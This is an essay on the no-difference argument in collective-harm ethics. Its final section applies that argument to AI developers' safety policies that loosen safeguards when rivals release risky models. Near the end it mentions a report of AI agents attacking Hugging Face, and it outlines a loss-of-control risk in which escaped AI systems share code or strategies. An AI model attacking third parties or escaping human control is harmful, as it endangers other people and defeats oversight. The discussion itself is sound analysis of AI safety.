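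Her own objection is that an act must be of some use to count as anyone's fair share. She imagines that Small, one of the people pushing the car, is an adult with the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' work gets no easier. Small may owe the others some useful favour, but it would be strange to say that he owes them a push. It would be just as strange to say that I owe a pint of water that relieves nobody's thirst. It also isn't enough to say that I should give up my water because the others gave up theirs, since I could give mine up by pouring it on the ground.

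Nefsky thinks fairness can add to a reason that people already have. If thousands of people as weak as Small had to push a car together, she would agree that each had a reason to push. But she would explain this by showing that each push could help, as she later tried to do with her condition about superfluous acts. She makes the same objection to Kutz, to followers of Kant, and to those who think we should do what a virtuous person would do. Giving water that helps nobody is wasteful, she says, and a virtuous person doesn't waste water.

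This objection seems to have less force against free riding than against Cullity's view. The passenger can be fair to the others without paying, by walking to work. They object that she takes the ride and leaves them to pay for it. But if she burned three dollars and then jumped the barrier, she would have given up as much as they have, and they would still have a complaint. So if she rides, fairness seems to require a payment that is of some use to the subway, as Nefsky would expect.

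Whether fairness requires restraint also depends on how many other people are restraining themselves. Cullity accepts that if nobody has started to do what the group ought to do, no one is being unfair by not doing it. A thousand torturers who all turn their dials are not taking advantage of one another, however badly they treat the victim. Nefsky points out that fairness then gives no reason for restraint when such a reason is most needed.

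If a few people restrain themselves, they have some complaint against those who don't. Suppose a hundred fishing firms could save a stock if each gave up a tenth of its catch, but only five have done so. The other 95 are leaving the work to those five, which gives each of the 95 some reason to cut back. But fairness doesn't require any firm to give up its whole catch to make up for the others, because that would be ten times its share. And if five firms can't save the stock and nobody else is likely to join them, it is doubtful, on Nefsky's view, that a sixth firm would contribute to anything by cutting back.

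Fairness can therefore require someone to give up about as much as others have given up for the same purpose, such as a subway fare or a tenth of a catch. It can't require a firm to go out of business when its competitors have given up only a small part of their profits. Within that limit, it applies to firms as much as to people, since a firm can benefit from precautions that its competitors pay for.

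### George's integrity

Williams objects to what he calls negative responsibility, the utilitarian view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. On this view, George would be answerable for his zealous rival's research if he turned down the laboratory job, because he could have kept the rival out by taking it. Williams thinks this ignores the idea that each person has a special responsibility for his own actions.

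Williams connects this idea with integrity. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposition to chemical weapons is one of George's. A utilitarian has to treat it as one preference among many, which George should set aside whenever other people's plans make that the best option. Williams thinks this would cut George off from the convictions he acts on, and he concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in this case.

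Williams reaches a different verdict in his other example, in which a traveller called Jim arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers' captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim shoots one himself. Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should do it, but he doesn't think the answer is obvious or that Jim could find it just by counting lives.

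Critics reply that people who refuse in such cases are keeping their own hands clean at other people's expense. Gardner imagines kidnappers who will torture a hundred people to death unless he tortures one, and he thinks torturing the one is the only justified choice. He sympathizes with the view that everyone has as much reason to prevent other people's wrongs as to avoid their own. On that view, caring more about one's own wrongs is squeamish or self-indulgent.

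Williams later answered that a person can act on a conviction without thinking about his own virtue. Someone who feeds a hungry man is self-indulgent only if he does it to be a generous person, rather than because the man is hungry. George can therefore refuse the job without vanity, but this doesn't fully answer the critics. If he objects to the weapons because of what they do to people, he should also care that his rival will develop them faster. Williams has to say that George's commitment includes not making the weapons himself, even if he could slow the research by joining it.

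Gardner shows why this needs more than the fact that George is responsible for his own acts. In Gardner's example, he has promised to submit a paper. Only he can keep that promise, but everyone else might have just as much reason to see that he keeps it. Similarly, only George can refuse his job offer, but it doesn't follow that he should care more about refusing it than about what his rival will do. Gardner does think that people should usually attend to their own wrongs first, because they are better placed to prevent those than anyone else's. That gives George good reason to distrust a clever argument for joining a weapons programme, unless he knows that taking the job would prevent something worse.

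If Williams is right, integrity can outweigh a salary that George's family badly needs, together with the benefit of keeping out a more dangerous chemist, but probably not nineteen lives. It gives no reason to refuse to a chemist who never objected to weapons research, so it can't show that everyone in George's position should refuse. Integrity is harder still to apply to a firm, which has no convictions apart from those of the people who run it. When a firm abandons principles it has announced, the complaint will usually be that it broke its word to staff or customers who relied on it. Its employees, though, may have commitments like George's and can resign because of them.

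### Organizing first, and restraint in the meantime

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, discusses harm that results from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongs we can attribute to the acts one by one. For example, a few drivers who keep their consciences clean by not driving do little for people who breathe polluted air. Kahn asks what duties would protect those people. As a contractualist, she tests a set of duties by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject it in favour of a better one. She assumes that most people will comply with these duties but some won't.

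One possible duty is never to do anything that sometimes combines with other people's acts to cause serious harm. Kahn thinks people could reasonably reject this as too restrictive. It would forbid well-off people from moving to a poor neighbourhood, because the residents suffer if too many well-off people arrive. She prefers a duty that is based on Nefsky's account of helping and applies only when there is a serious risk of harm that is not yet inevitable.

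Kahn compares this with a duty based on Parfit's smallest group. Suppose 20 people release chemical A into a lake, 30 release B and 40 release C. If any amounts of the three chemicals mix, they produce a gas that kills six people. The smallest group that could prevent this is the 20 people who release A, so only they would have to stop. Kahn thinks this is unfair to them, since the others are related to the deaths in much the same way. The duty is also unreliable, because the gas will still form if even one of the 20 fails to comply.

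The table gives an estimate of how unreliable it is, assuming that each person with a duty to stop independently has a 95% chance of complying and that everyone without that duty carries on.

| Who has a duty to stop | Number of people | Chance of preventing the gas |
|---|---|---|
| Only those releasing A | 20 | 36% |
| Everyone releasing A, B or C | 90 | 56% |

The wider duty protects the victims better, but they still die in 44% of cases. So even when nearly everyone is conscientious, individual restraint may not be enough to save them.

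Kahn thinks that people's main duty is therefore to organize. A government can decide who has to do what, divide the burdens fairly and penalize those who don't comply, and people are more willing to make sacrifices when they expect others to do the same. What an individual should do depends on existing institutions and on how others respond. She might join a political party, put pressure on the government or help to found a new organization. Because organizing can take years, Kahn adds an interim duty of restraint for cases where serious harm is imminent. This pro tanto duty can allow exceptions, as when a city asks people not to drive diesel cars in its centre but exempts those with physical disabilities. Once fair and effective institutions are in place, people no longer have the interim duty, but they have to follow the rules and make sure the institutions stay fair and effective.

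The no-difference argument applies to organizing too, since one more signature on a petition is unlikely to change the law. Kahn's answer has to be that the victims could reasonably reject any set of duties that excused everyone on this ground. She accepts that people are free to act when their restraint can't help to prevent the harm, so George has no interim duty to refuse the job if someone else is certain to take it. He could still have a duty to work for a ban on the research.

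Kahn leaves open how much these duties can demand and whether they fall on those who contribute to the harm, those who benefit from it, those who are able to organize, or everyone. She admits that organizing may be very burdensome at first, because people who profit from the current arrangements will resist. Her argument is about individuals, but it seems to apply at least as well to firms, which often have lobbyists and trade associations and can do far more than a single driver to bring about common rules. A firm that opposes rules binding all its competitors can hardly excuse its own conduct by saying that those competitors won't stop.

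## Rules and universal principles

Kahn tests a set of duties by asking what would happen if most people complied with it. A more familiar question is "What if everyone did that?", and people usually answer that not everyone will. Under four theories, that may not be an adequate reply: Kant's test of maxims, Derek Parfit's Kantian contractualism, rule consequentialism and Donald Regan's co-operative utilitarianism.

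A town of 1,000 households shares one reservoir during a drought. The water will last until the rains come if at least 900 households leave their lawns unwatered, and will run out otherwise. In one version of the case, 950 households, including Nora's, are willing to hold back. In the other, only 300 are, again including hers. Nora's choice makes no difference in either version. If she waters her lawn in the first, the other 949 households are still enough, and in the second the water runs out whatever she does.

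### Kant's test of maxims

Kant's test applies to a maxim, which is the principle a person acts on, including the reason for acting. Budolfson, in *The Inefficacy Objection to Deontology*, follows a standard reading with four steps:

1. State the maxim on which you propose to act.
2. Imagine a world where everyone acts on it in the same circumstances, as if by a law of nature.
3. Ask whether such a world is conceivable. If it isn't, you have a perfect duty not to act on the maxim, with no exceptions for what you would like to do.
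4. Ask whether you could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world. If you couldn't, you have an imperfect duty, which allows some exceptions.

Suppose Nora's maxim is to water her lawn whenever it looks dry. She can conceive of a world where everyone does this, but she can't rationally will it, because it would use up the water she needs to drink. Her maxim fails even if her neighbours won't all do the same, because the test is whether she is allowing herself something that she couldn't want everyone to be allowed.

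She may have a more specific maxim, however, and the verdict depends on which one it is.

| Nora's maxim | If everyone acted on it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Water my lawn whenever it looks dry | The taps would run dry | Fails |
| Water my lawn when too few others are holding back to save the reservoir | People would water only when the reservoir was already lost | Passes |
| Water my lawn when enough others are holding back without me | All 950 willing households might start watering | Fails, unless they can agree on which 50 may water |

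The test can give Nora a reason for restraint when 950 households are willing, but perhaps none when only 300 are. Considering fairness led to much the same result.

Nora can't pick whichever maxim suits her. If she would water her lawn no matter how many others held back, she isn't really acting on the second maxim. Pinkert similarly judged the factory owners by what they would have done if others had behaved differently.

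A small change in the wording of an AI developer's maxim can affect whether the developer could want everyone to act on it. "Release a risky capability when it is profitable" seems to fail this test, since a developer could hardly want every competitor to follow it. "Release it when a rival already has" passes, because if everyone followed it, nobody would go first and the capability would never come out. But "release it when a rival is about to" could lead every developer to release at once, each expecting the others to, although none wanted to be first. The second maxim also passes no matter how much harm a second release would add to the first, so passing the test doesn't show that the release is harmless.

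The test can also rule out innocent choices. Kant had no children and devoted his life to philosophy, which is harmless if a few people do it but would be disastrous if everyone did. Parfit calls this the Threshold Objection. Kant could avoid it by adding "as long as enough other people have children" to his maxim, but the result has the same form as Nora's third maxim, to water as long as enough others hold back. The difference seems to be that most parents want their children, while Nora's neighbours are giving something up. The four steps don't include that difference, so a Kantian needs some other basis for it.

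### Principles that everyone could choose

In *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) starts instead from Kant's remarks about consent. On his reading, Kant thought it wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to if they knew the relevant facts. Suppose that you and a stranger, Black, are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. You could rationally choose either, because you have reason to care about Black's life as well as your leg. Black is young and could not rationally choose to die so that you can keep your leg. Saving her life is the only act you could both rationally consent to, so the rescuers should do it even if you refuse.

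In *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit applied a similar idea to general principles. On the view he called Kantian contractualism, everyone ought to follow the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will. This view tests principles for everyone instead of the agent's own maxim, so Nora can't change the verdict by redescribing hers. It also requires that everyone, not just the agent, could rationally will the principle. Even keen gardeners could rationally choose a principle against watering lawns in a drought, since they would lose a green lawn but keep their drinking water. People who would suffer badly without tap water could not rationally choose a principle that let everyone water their lawns.

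The test still doesn't settle what Nora should do when only 300 households are willing. "Never water your lawn in a drought" and "never do so unless too few others are holding back" would have the same effects if everyone accepted them, because enough people would hold back. Considering only universal acceptance therefore gives no basis for choosing between these principles, although they differ on whether Nora may water her lawn when most people ignore them both. Parfit gives the example of pacifism, which has good effects if everyone is a pacifist and may have terrible ones if some people are aggressors.

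Parfit argued that the principles everyone could rationally will are the ones that would make things go best. If he is right, his Kantian contractualism agrees with rule consequentialism about which acts are wrong, and it has the same problem with people who don't comply.

### Following the best rule alone

*The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* (Hooker, 2020) defines rule consequentialism as the view that an act is wrong if, only if, and because the best code of rules forbids it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if people widely internalized it, so that it shaped their motives as well as their beliefs. Hooker counts the burden of teaching the rules against a code, so the best code can't be too long, complicated or demanding.

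A rule against watering lawns in a drought is easy to learn and protects everyone's drinking water, so it would probably belong in the code. Nora would then have a reason not to water that doesn't depend on the effect of her own lawn. Hooker defends the theory because it fits our considered judgments about right and wrong better than its rivals do. His argument doesn't begin with a commitment to doing the most good, so he sees no incoherence in a consequentialist keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good.

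When only 300 households are willing, an unconditional rule requires Nora to give up her lawn even though this achieves nothing. David Lyons objected in 1965 that such requirements are unfair. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, goes further and argues that people sometimes lack sufficient reason to do what rule consequentialism requires. Parfit's final theory implies rule consequentialism. According to Portmore, Parfit must therefore either give up that theory or accept that we sometimes have decisive reason to act wrongly, which would make morality less important than Parfit believed.

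Following the best rule when others don't can also do harm. In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, Regan (1980) imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and can't influence each other. The outcomes have the same values as in the High-Low game.

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff doesn't push | 0 | 6 |

The best rule for both of them is to push. But if Poof isn't going to push, Whiff brings about the worst outcome instead of the second best by following the rule. In the drought, Nora would lose only her lawn by following the rule alone, but here following it alone also prevents a good outcome.

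Hooker's code includes an overriding rule to prevent disasters. If the zero in the table stood for many deaths, this rule would require Whiff not to push once he knew that Poof wouldn't. The rule doesn't apply when the loss is moderate, because Hooker doesn't want it to become a general requirement to do the most good. It also can't require Nora to save the reservoir when nothing she does would save it.

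A more general reply is to build other people's behaviour into the rules. As Hooker reports, Parfit replied to Portmore in 2017 that rules should have the best effects at different rates of acceptance, and that one such rule would tell people not to make sacrifices that "would do no good whatever". Hooker and Fletcher, in *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, discuss two ways of allowing for people who reject the rules. Hooker has defended a fixed-rate version, which tests rules at a single level of acceptance somewhat below 100%, while Michael Ridge prefers a variable-rate version, which tests them at every level.

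Suppose that in Nora's town a green lawn is worth 1 unit to a household, having water until the rains is worth 10, and everyone who rejects the rule waters their lawn. Those who accept the conditional rule know how many others are willing. The table shows how the choice of rule affects the total value for the 1,000 households.

| Rule | 95% accept it | 30% accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold back | 10,050 | 700 |
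| Hold back unless too few others will | 10,050 | 1,000 |

A test at 95% acceptance can't distinguish between the two rules, but the conditional rule does better in a test that includes lower acceptance rates. Under that rule, Nora may water when only 300 households are willing, so Lyons's and Portmore's objections no longer apply to this version of the case.

Parfit's exception needs careful wording. When 950 households are willing, Nora's sacrifice does no good, and neither does any of the other 949. If they all used the exception as he worded it, the taps would run dry. A rule consequentialist therefore has to limit the exception to cases in which too few other people are following the rule. Nora then has to hold back when 950 are willing, even though watering her lawn would make no difference. She can then ask Portmore's question of why she should care about a rule that is achieving its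 purpose without her. Fairness to her neighbours is a plausible answer, but then her reason to hold back may come from fairness rather than from the rule.

Parfit's support for rule consequentialism also changed his view on whether moral theory needs to appeal to what people do together. In 1988 he thought it never needed to. By 2017, according to Hooker, one of Parfit's two main arguments for rule consequentialism was that the theory explains what is wrong with tiny or imperceptible harms to many people by appealing to "the combined effects of what we and others together do".

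### Co-operating with whoever is willing

A conditional rule also has the weakness that everyone can follow it and still bring about a bad outcome. Suppose all 1,000 households accept "hold back unless too few others will", but each expects the others to water. They all water and the taps run dry, yet nobody has broken the rule. Regan finds the same weakness in act utilitarianism, which this discussion calls act consequentialism. Whiff and Poof both satisfy the theory if neither pushes, although they then get 6 instead of 10.

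Regan wants a theory that is "adaptable", by which he means that the people who satisfy it, however many there are, together produce the best outcome they can, given what everyone else does.

| Theory | Does a lone follower always do the best he can? | If everyone follows it, do they always get the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | Yes | No: Whiff and Poof may get 6 |
| Do your part in the best pattern for everyone | No: Whiff may get 0 by pushing alone | Yes |
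| Co-operative utilitarianism | Yes | Yes |

Regan proves that no theory of the form "do the act that …" can be adaptable. A forum post, *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, explains that traditional theories treat people as choosing between options, such as pushing and not pushing, that we can describe without mentioning motives. Regan's theory also specifies how people should decide. Each person should identify the others who are willing and able to co-operate, then do his part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. Regan finds an early version of this idea in a neglected 1936 passage by the economist Roy Harrod. Harrod wrote that before following a useful practice that most people ignore, we should ask whether the gains would outweigh the losses if only conscientious people followed it.

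If only 300 households in Nora's town are willing to co-operate, the best plan is for all of them to water. If 950 are willing, the best plan is for 900 to hold back and 50 to water, since the town can sustain 100 green lawns and the unwilling households account for only 50. Co-operative utilitarianism therefore doesn't require everyone to hold back, and Nora may water if hers is one of the households chosen to do so. But the households need a way to choose, such as a lottery.

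Finding out who is willing to co-operate takes time. If Whiff and Poof's buttons worked only for a second, the two might miss their chance while still identifying each other as co-operators. Regan sets aside such effects of the decision procedure when he asks whether a theory is adaptable, and he admits that this slightly weakens his case.

Parfit thinks that act consequentialists don't need Regan's theory. They can add that a group acts rightly only if it produces the best outcome it can. Whiff and Poof can each predict, as in High-Low, that the other will aim for the outcome that stands out. Parfit takes this idea of a salient option from the economist Thomas Schelling. If two people have to call the same side of a coin without talking, most will call heads because they expect the other to do so. This doesn't require a special moral theory, since two egoists who both wanted the best outcome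 could do it equally well.

Regan had already considered the reply that it is obvious what Whiff and Poof should do. He agrees, but denies that act utilitarianism explains why, because they would satisfy it equally well if neither pushed. He is talking about what is objectively right, whereas Parfit is talking about what they have reason to do when they decide. Parfit's reply seems sufficient for Whiff and Poof at the moment of choice. It works less well in the town, where nothing singles out 50 particular households to water. The obvious plan there is for everyone to hold back, which leaves 50 places unused but is much easier to agree on. If Nora suspects that many of her neighbours are hoping to be among the 50 who water, she can no longer be sure that 900 will hold back without her, and the ordinary argument from a small chance of a large harm gives her a reason to hold back too.

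### Why Kantians face the problem too

The philosopher Maike Albertzart thinks that Parfit changed Kant's theory more than he needed to, and that the changes make it harder to understand what individuals owe when they act alongside many others. Her own solution stays closer to Kant by using imperfect duties, which require someone to adopt a goal, such as helping people in need, but don't require every act that would serve it. On this view, Nora might have to make saving water one of her goals and act on it regularly, but she would not do wrong each time she filled a watering can.

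How much an imperfect duty demands depends on how we read Kant. On the rigorist interpretation, nobody may pass up an available act of beneficence merely to pursue a non-moral interest. Galvin's *Kant on Imperfect Duties* defends the latitudinal interpretation, on which people sometimes may. The rigorist reading seems to forbid the frugal Ms. Green's occasional drive to the woods if staying at home would help anyone, so only the latitudinal reading clearly permits the drive, as Nefsky wants.

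Nefsky also thinks the obligation to drive less is imperfect, and she denies that drivers have even a pro tanto obligation to refrain on every occasion. But her objection to useless contributions applies to Kantians too. If Nora's goal is to keep water in her neighbours' taps, and leaving her lawn dry does nothing to help, the goal gives her no reason to leave it dry. Letting her choose when to hold back doesn't explain why she should ever do so. A Kantian might need to borrow Nefsky's account of helping.

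Budolfson argues that the problem affects deontological theories in general, meaning theories on which acts can be wrong for reasons other than their consequences. If a shopper's purchase changes nothing, as he assumes for the sake of argument, it doesn't add to anyone's suffering and probably doesn't raise the profits of the farms that cause the suffering. It also isn't obvious that the shopper is one of the people doing the harm. Budolfson points out that people in Australia and New Zealand eat about as much meat as Americans, but farmers there generally treat animals less cruelly, so he thinks American producers and government policies are the main cause of the cruelty.

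Kant's test doesn't clearly require restraint in these cases. Budolfson describes a conscientious shopper whose maxim is to respect other people's agency, avoid harming anyone, support just institutions and reforms, and otherwise pursue her own projects. This maxim passes all four steps of the test, yet if her purchases make no difference, she can act on it and still buy meat from factory farms.

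He adds two cases in which asking what it would be best for everyone to do leads to bad advice. In the first, you are caught in a huge stampede. Everyone would be safer if everyone stopped, but they won't, and if you stop you will be trampled for nothing. In the second, Charity A does slightly more good per dollar on average than Charity B, but your gift to A would make no noticeable difference given its enormous budget, while a gift to B would go directly to several desperately poor people. You should keep running and give to B. If universal principles imply otherwise, they are mistaken. But revising them to allow for what others will actually do may remove the shopper's reason not to buy the meat.

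Chappell would not count the stampede as a problem for any theory. He thinks that if other people are determined to do harm and you can't stop them, they are at fault and you needn't make a pointless sacrifice. In his view, inefficacy counts against a moral theory only if people who successfully follow the theory together bring about something it condemns. If 900 households must hold back to save the reservoir and only 300 would do so even if morality required it, those 300 can't save it together, just as Nora can't save it alone. What each of them should do therefore doesn't conflict with what they all should do. This seems right about the 300, but it doesn't remove Regan's difficulty, because when neither Whiff nor Poof pushes, both satisfy act utilitarianism and yet together do worse than they could have.

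Budolfson himself proposes that the more essential the harm behind an act is to that act, the stronger the reason against it. He imagines a skin cream that manufacturers can make only by painfully killing innocent people, each of whom yields enough for about 100,000 bottles. A rival cream involves as much harm in total, but only because of misconduct by suppliers and oil companies that better regulation could prevent. Even if no purchase affects anyone, Budolfson thinks it worse to buy the first cream. By contrast, buying avocados from a trade that violent criminals control need not be seriously wrong, because avocados can be grown without the criminals.

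The skin cream is a convincing example, but Budolfson's proposal seems to give Nora hardly any reason for restraint, since watering a lawn doesn't essentially involve making anyone go thirsty. The same may be true of driving, if cars can run on clean energy. The proposal explains why some products are especially objectionable, but it doesn't explain why people should avoid contributing to many ordinary collective harms.

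### Rules as devices

Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong because a rule forbids it. Act consequentialists may use the same rule to help them make better decisions. Hooker says that nearly all consequentialists recommend using rules this way, because people often lack the information to work out expected effects, make mistakes when they hurry, and underestimate harms to others when they stand to gain. People also need to trust one another, which would be difficult if everyone broke promises whenever their own calculations favoured it.

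If a rule is only a means of preventing harm, someone who knew that breaking it would do no harm would have no reason to keep it, except perhaps to protect a good habit. But such certainty is rare, and people who want to water their lawns are poor judges of whether the reservoir can spare the water. So a simple rule against watering may serve Nora better than calculating the effects every evening, even if she accepts act consequentialism.

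Hooker compares two ways of making a thousand decisions. The first leads to the best act 990 times and to disaster ten times. The second always leads to an act slightly worse than the best. The second may do far more good overall, but someone who checked only whether each decision was the best available would prefer the first.

A policy can also have a larger effect than a single act. Suppose that 950 households are willing to hold back, but one landlord owns 200 of the houses and decides whether to water their lawns. Watering one lawn would make no difference, but if he adopts a policy of watering them all, only 750 households will hold back and the taps will run dry. The same thing could happen if he decided one lawn at a time. The first 50 do no harm, because 900 households are still holding back, but the 51st empties the reservoir. Similarly, a company that sets one rule for hundreds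 of product releases can't excuse the rule by pointing out that each release has a negligible effect.

An act consequentialist can accept all of this, because adopting a policy is an act with a marginal effect. The harm that the landlord's policy would cause gives him an ordinary reason for restraint. It gives him no further reason to leave all 200 lawns dry if he can reliably stop after watering 50. He may well doubt that he can, especially if his tenants all want green lawns.

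Nora owns only one lawn, but other people may copy her. If 50 willing neighbours would start watering because she did, her choice would reduce the number not watering from 950 to 899, one fewer than the 900 needed. A well-known gardener or the first household in the street to turn on a sprinkler might have this much influence. Nora has much less if she waters at night behind a high hedge.

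## Withholding a risky AI capability that others may release

Companies that build the most advanced AI models publish policies on which capabilities they consider dangerous and which safeguards a model with those capabilities must have. By October 2025, thirteen organizations had published such a policy. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer to competitors' models when they assess the risk from their own. Some of these companies may lower their safeguards if a comparable model with weaker ones is already available. Their reason, that strict safeguards would no longer make the world safer, is a version of the no-difference argument.

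The companies are measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds relative to a stated baseline. Other industries do this too. A principle in European transport regulation, for example, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But Williams and colleagues, in their brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, say that using a competitor as the baseline seems unusual. An aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that biologists sometimes reason this way about a virus that several laboratories already study, but those laboratories are strictly regulated.

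### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. Its example was a developer so reckless that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe unless stopped. By May 2025 the condition was less strict. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It promised to acknowledge the overall risk in that case and press the US government to reduce it.

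OpenAI introduced a similar clause in April 2025. It first has to confirm rigorously that another developer has a model with a dangerous capability and no comparable safeguards. It may then adjust its own safeguards, but only if it

1. judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
2. publicly acknowledges the change, and
3. keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to prove it.

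The no-difference argument can't explain the third condition. If a rival's model has made strict safeguards pointless, safeguards slightly stricter than the rival's are pointless too. OpenAI says it wants to avoid a race to the bottom, so it must think its own conduct affects what other developers do. The condition helps if two companies both adopt it, because neither can then make its safeguards weaker than the other's. But the developer with the weakest safeguards still determines how far the others can weaken theirs, and a more careless newcomer can let them all go further.

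Google DeepMind argued in September 2025 that some safeguards would reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". It also said it might lower the recommended security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Such safeguards resemble the medicines of Hindriks's three nurses, which work only together. The comparison fits well if a thief wants any capable model and can choose which company to rob, but less well if the thief can get into only one company.

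Meta's February 2025 policy used the strictest test. A model counted as a critical risk only if the catastrophe in question "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies each released a model that would enable the same attack, the attack could happen with either model alone, so on a literal reading neither model would be a critical risk. Parfit's two gunmen have the same excuse. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied the test.

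*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, still listed these versions of the OpenAI, Google and Meta policies in December 2025. OpenAI's clause may not last, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face.

### Why Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause

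In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep the risk acceptable. In February 2026 the company replaced this pledge with a plan for what it would do by itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons when it announced the change. First, the capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the question, because more powerful models were available by the time it was finished. This ambiguity left Anthropic with a weak case for asking others to act. Second,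 governments had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards. Anthropic cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

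Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, allows the company to justify going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers' systems pose anyway. If this reasoning plays a major role in a decision, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it, not just the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The company must also report how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic has added three commitments that depend on its competitors.

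| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying if necessary |
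| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The second commitment resembles the conditional rules under which people hold back when enough others do, but "enough" here means everyone. If six competitors each had an independent 90% chance of meeting the condition, the chance that all six would meet it would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%. Neither of the first two commitments applies when a few developers are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is when the no-difference argument is most tempting. Both also cover only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that was dangerous only because it could break into computer systems would not trigger them.

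The Indian Express's *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. This is too strong, since Anthropic dropped its promise to stop but may still choose to, as it made explicit in April 2026.

Critics object to the broken promise more than to the new rules. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. In a follow-up post, thezvi adds that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that if Anthropic had meant to pause only if others made similar commitments, it could have said so from the beginning. The old pledge already contained a clause about rivals, so it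 was not entirely unconditional. But Anthropic gave up the pledge before that clause was needed. In the new policy, it acknowledged that no careful developer had yet had to pause while careless ones moved ahead, and said that it wanted to prepare for this. People who relied on the promise can object that it was broken regardless of how much risk the company adds, so the no-difference argument doesn't answer their complaint.

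The policies give different reasons for taking rivals into account.

| Policy | Why rivals matter | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Its own addition to the risk would be small | Expected effects, with a duty to seek regulation |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Strict safeguards may not lower the total risk | Expected effects, including influence on other developers |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Some safeguards work only if everyone has them | Whether one company's restraint can help |
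| Meta, 2025 | The catastrophe might happen without its model | Marginal effect alone |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Pausing alone might make the world less safe | Expected effects, with rules conditional on what others do |

In these clauses, the companies base their restraint mainly on its effects, so whether they hold back when they should depends largely on how accurately they estimate those effects. None of the clauses rules out supplying a dangerous capability as wrong in itself, as an objection based on complicity or integrity might.

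### Whether the total risk stays the same

Before lowering its safeguards, a company would have to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that matching them would not raise the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably do any of this. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not determined whether its own model had passed a capability threshold. A company would know much less about a competitor's model, and companies often keep their safeguards secret. Commercial pressure may also lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals'.

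The conditions under which the total risk would stay the same depend on the kind of risk. For deliberate misuse, such as a terrorist seeking help with a biological weapon, Williams and colleagues list three:

| Condition | Why it may fail |
|---|---|
| Bad actors know about the rival's risky model | They may know only the more famous model, or not realize that any model could help them |
| They can switch to it easily | It may be harder to run, especially if they have to set it up on their own computers |
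| Using both models gives them no advantage | Each model may be good at a different part of the task |

They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

Accidents differ from deliberate misuse because people can be harmed without seeking out a dangerous model. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice or encourages a suicidal user, the number of victims will tend to rise with the number of users. A company that removes its safeguards exposes its own customers, who were safe from the rival's model because they weren't using it. This is a good reason to keep the safeguards, but not necessarily to withhold the whole product. If the company withdrew it, some customers would switch to the rival's and might be worse off.

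If the danger is that humans will lose control of an AI system, a second risky model can add a second chance of disaster. Williams and colleagues note that if each model has a 1% chance of causing disaster, having two roughly doubles the probability compared with having one. Escaped systems might also share code or strategies, which would make their combined danger greater than the sum of their separate risks.

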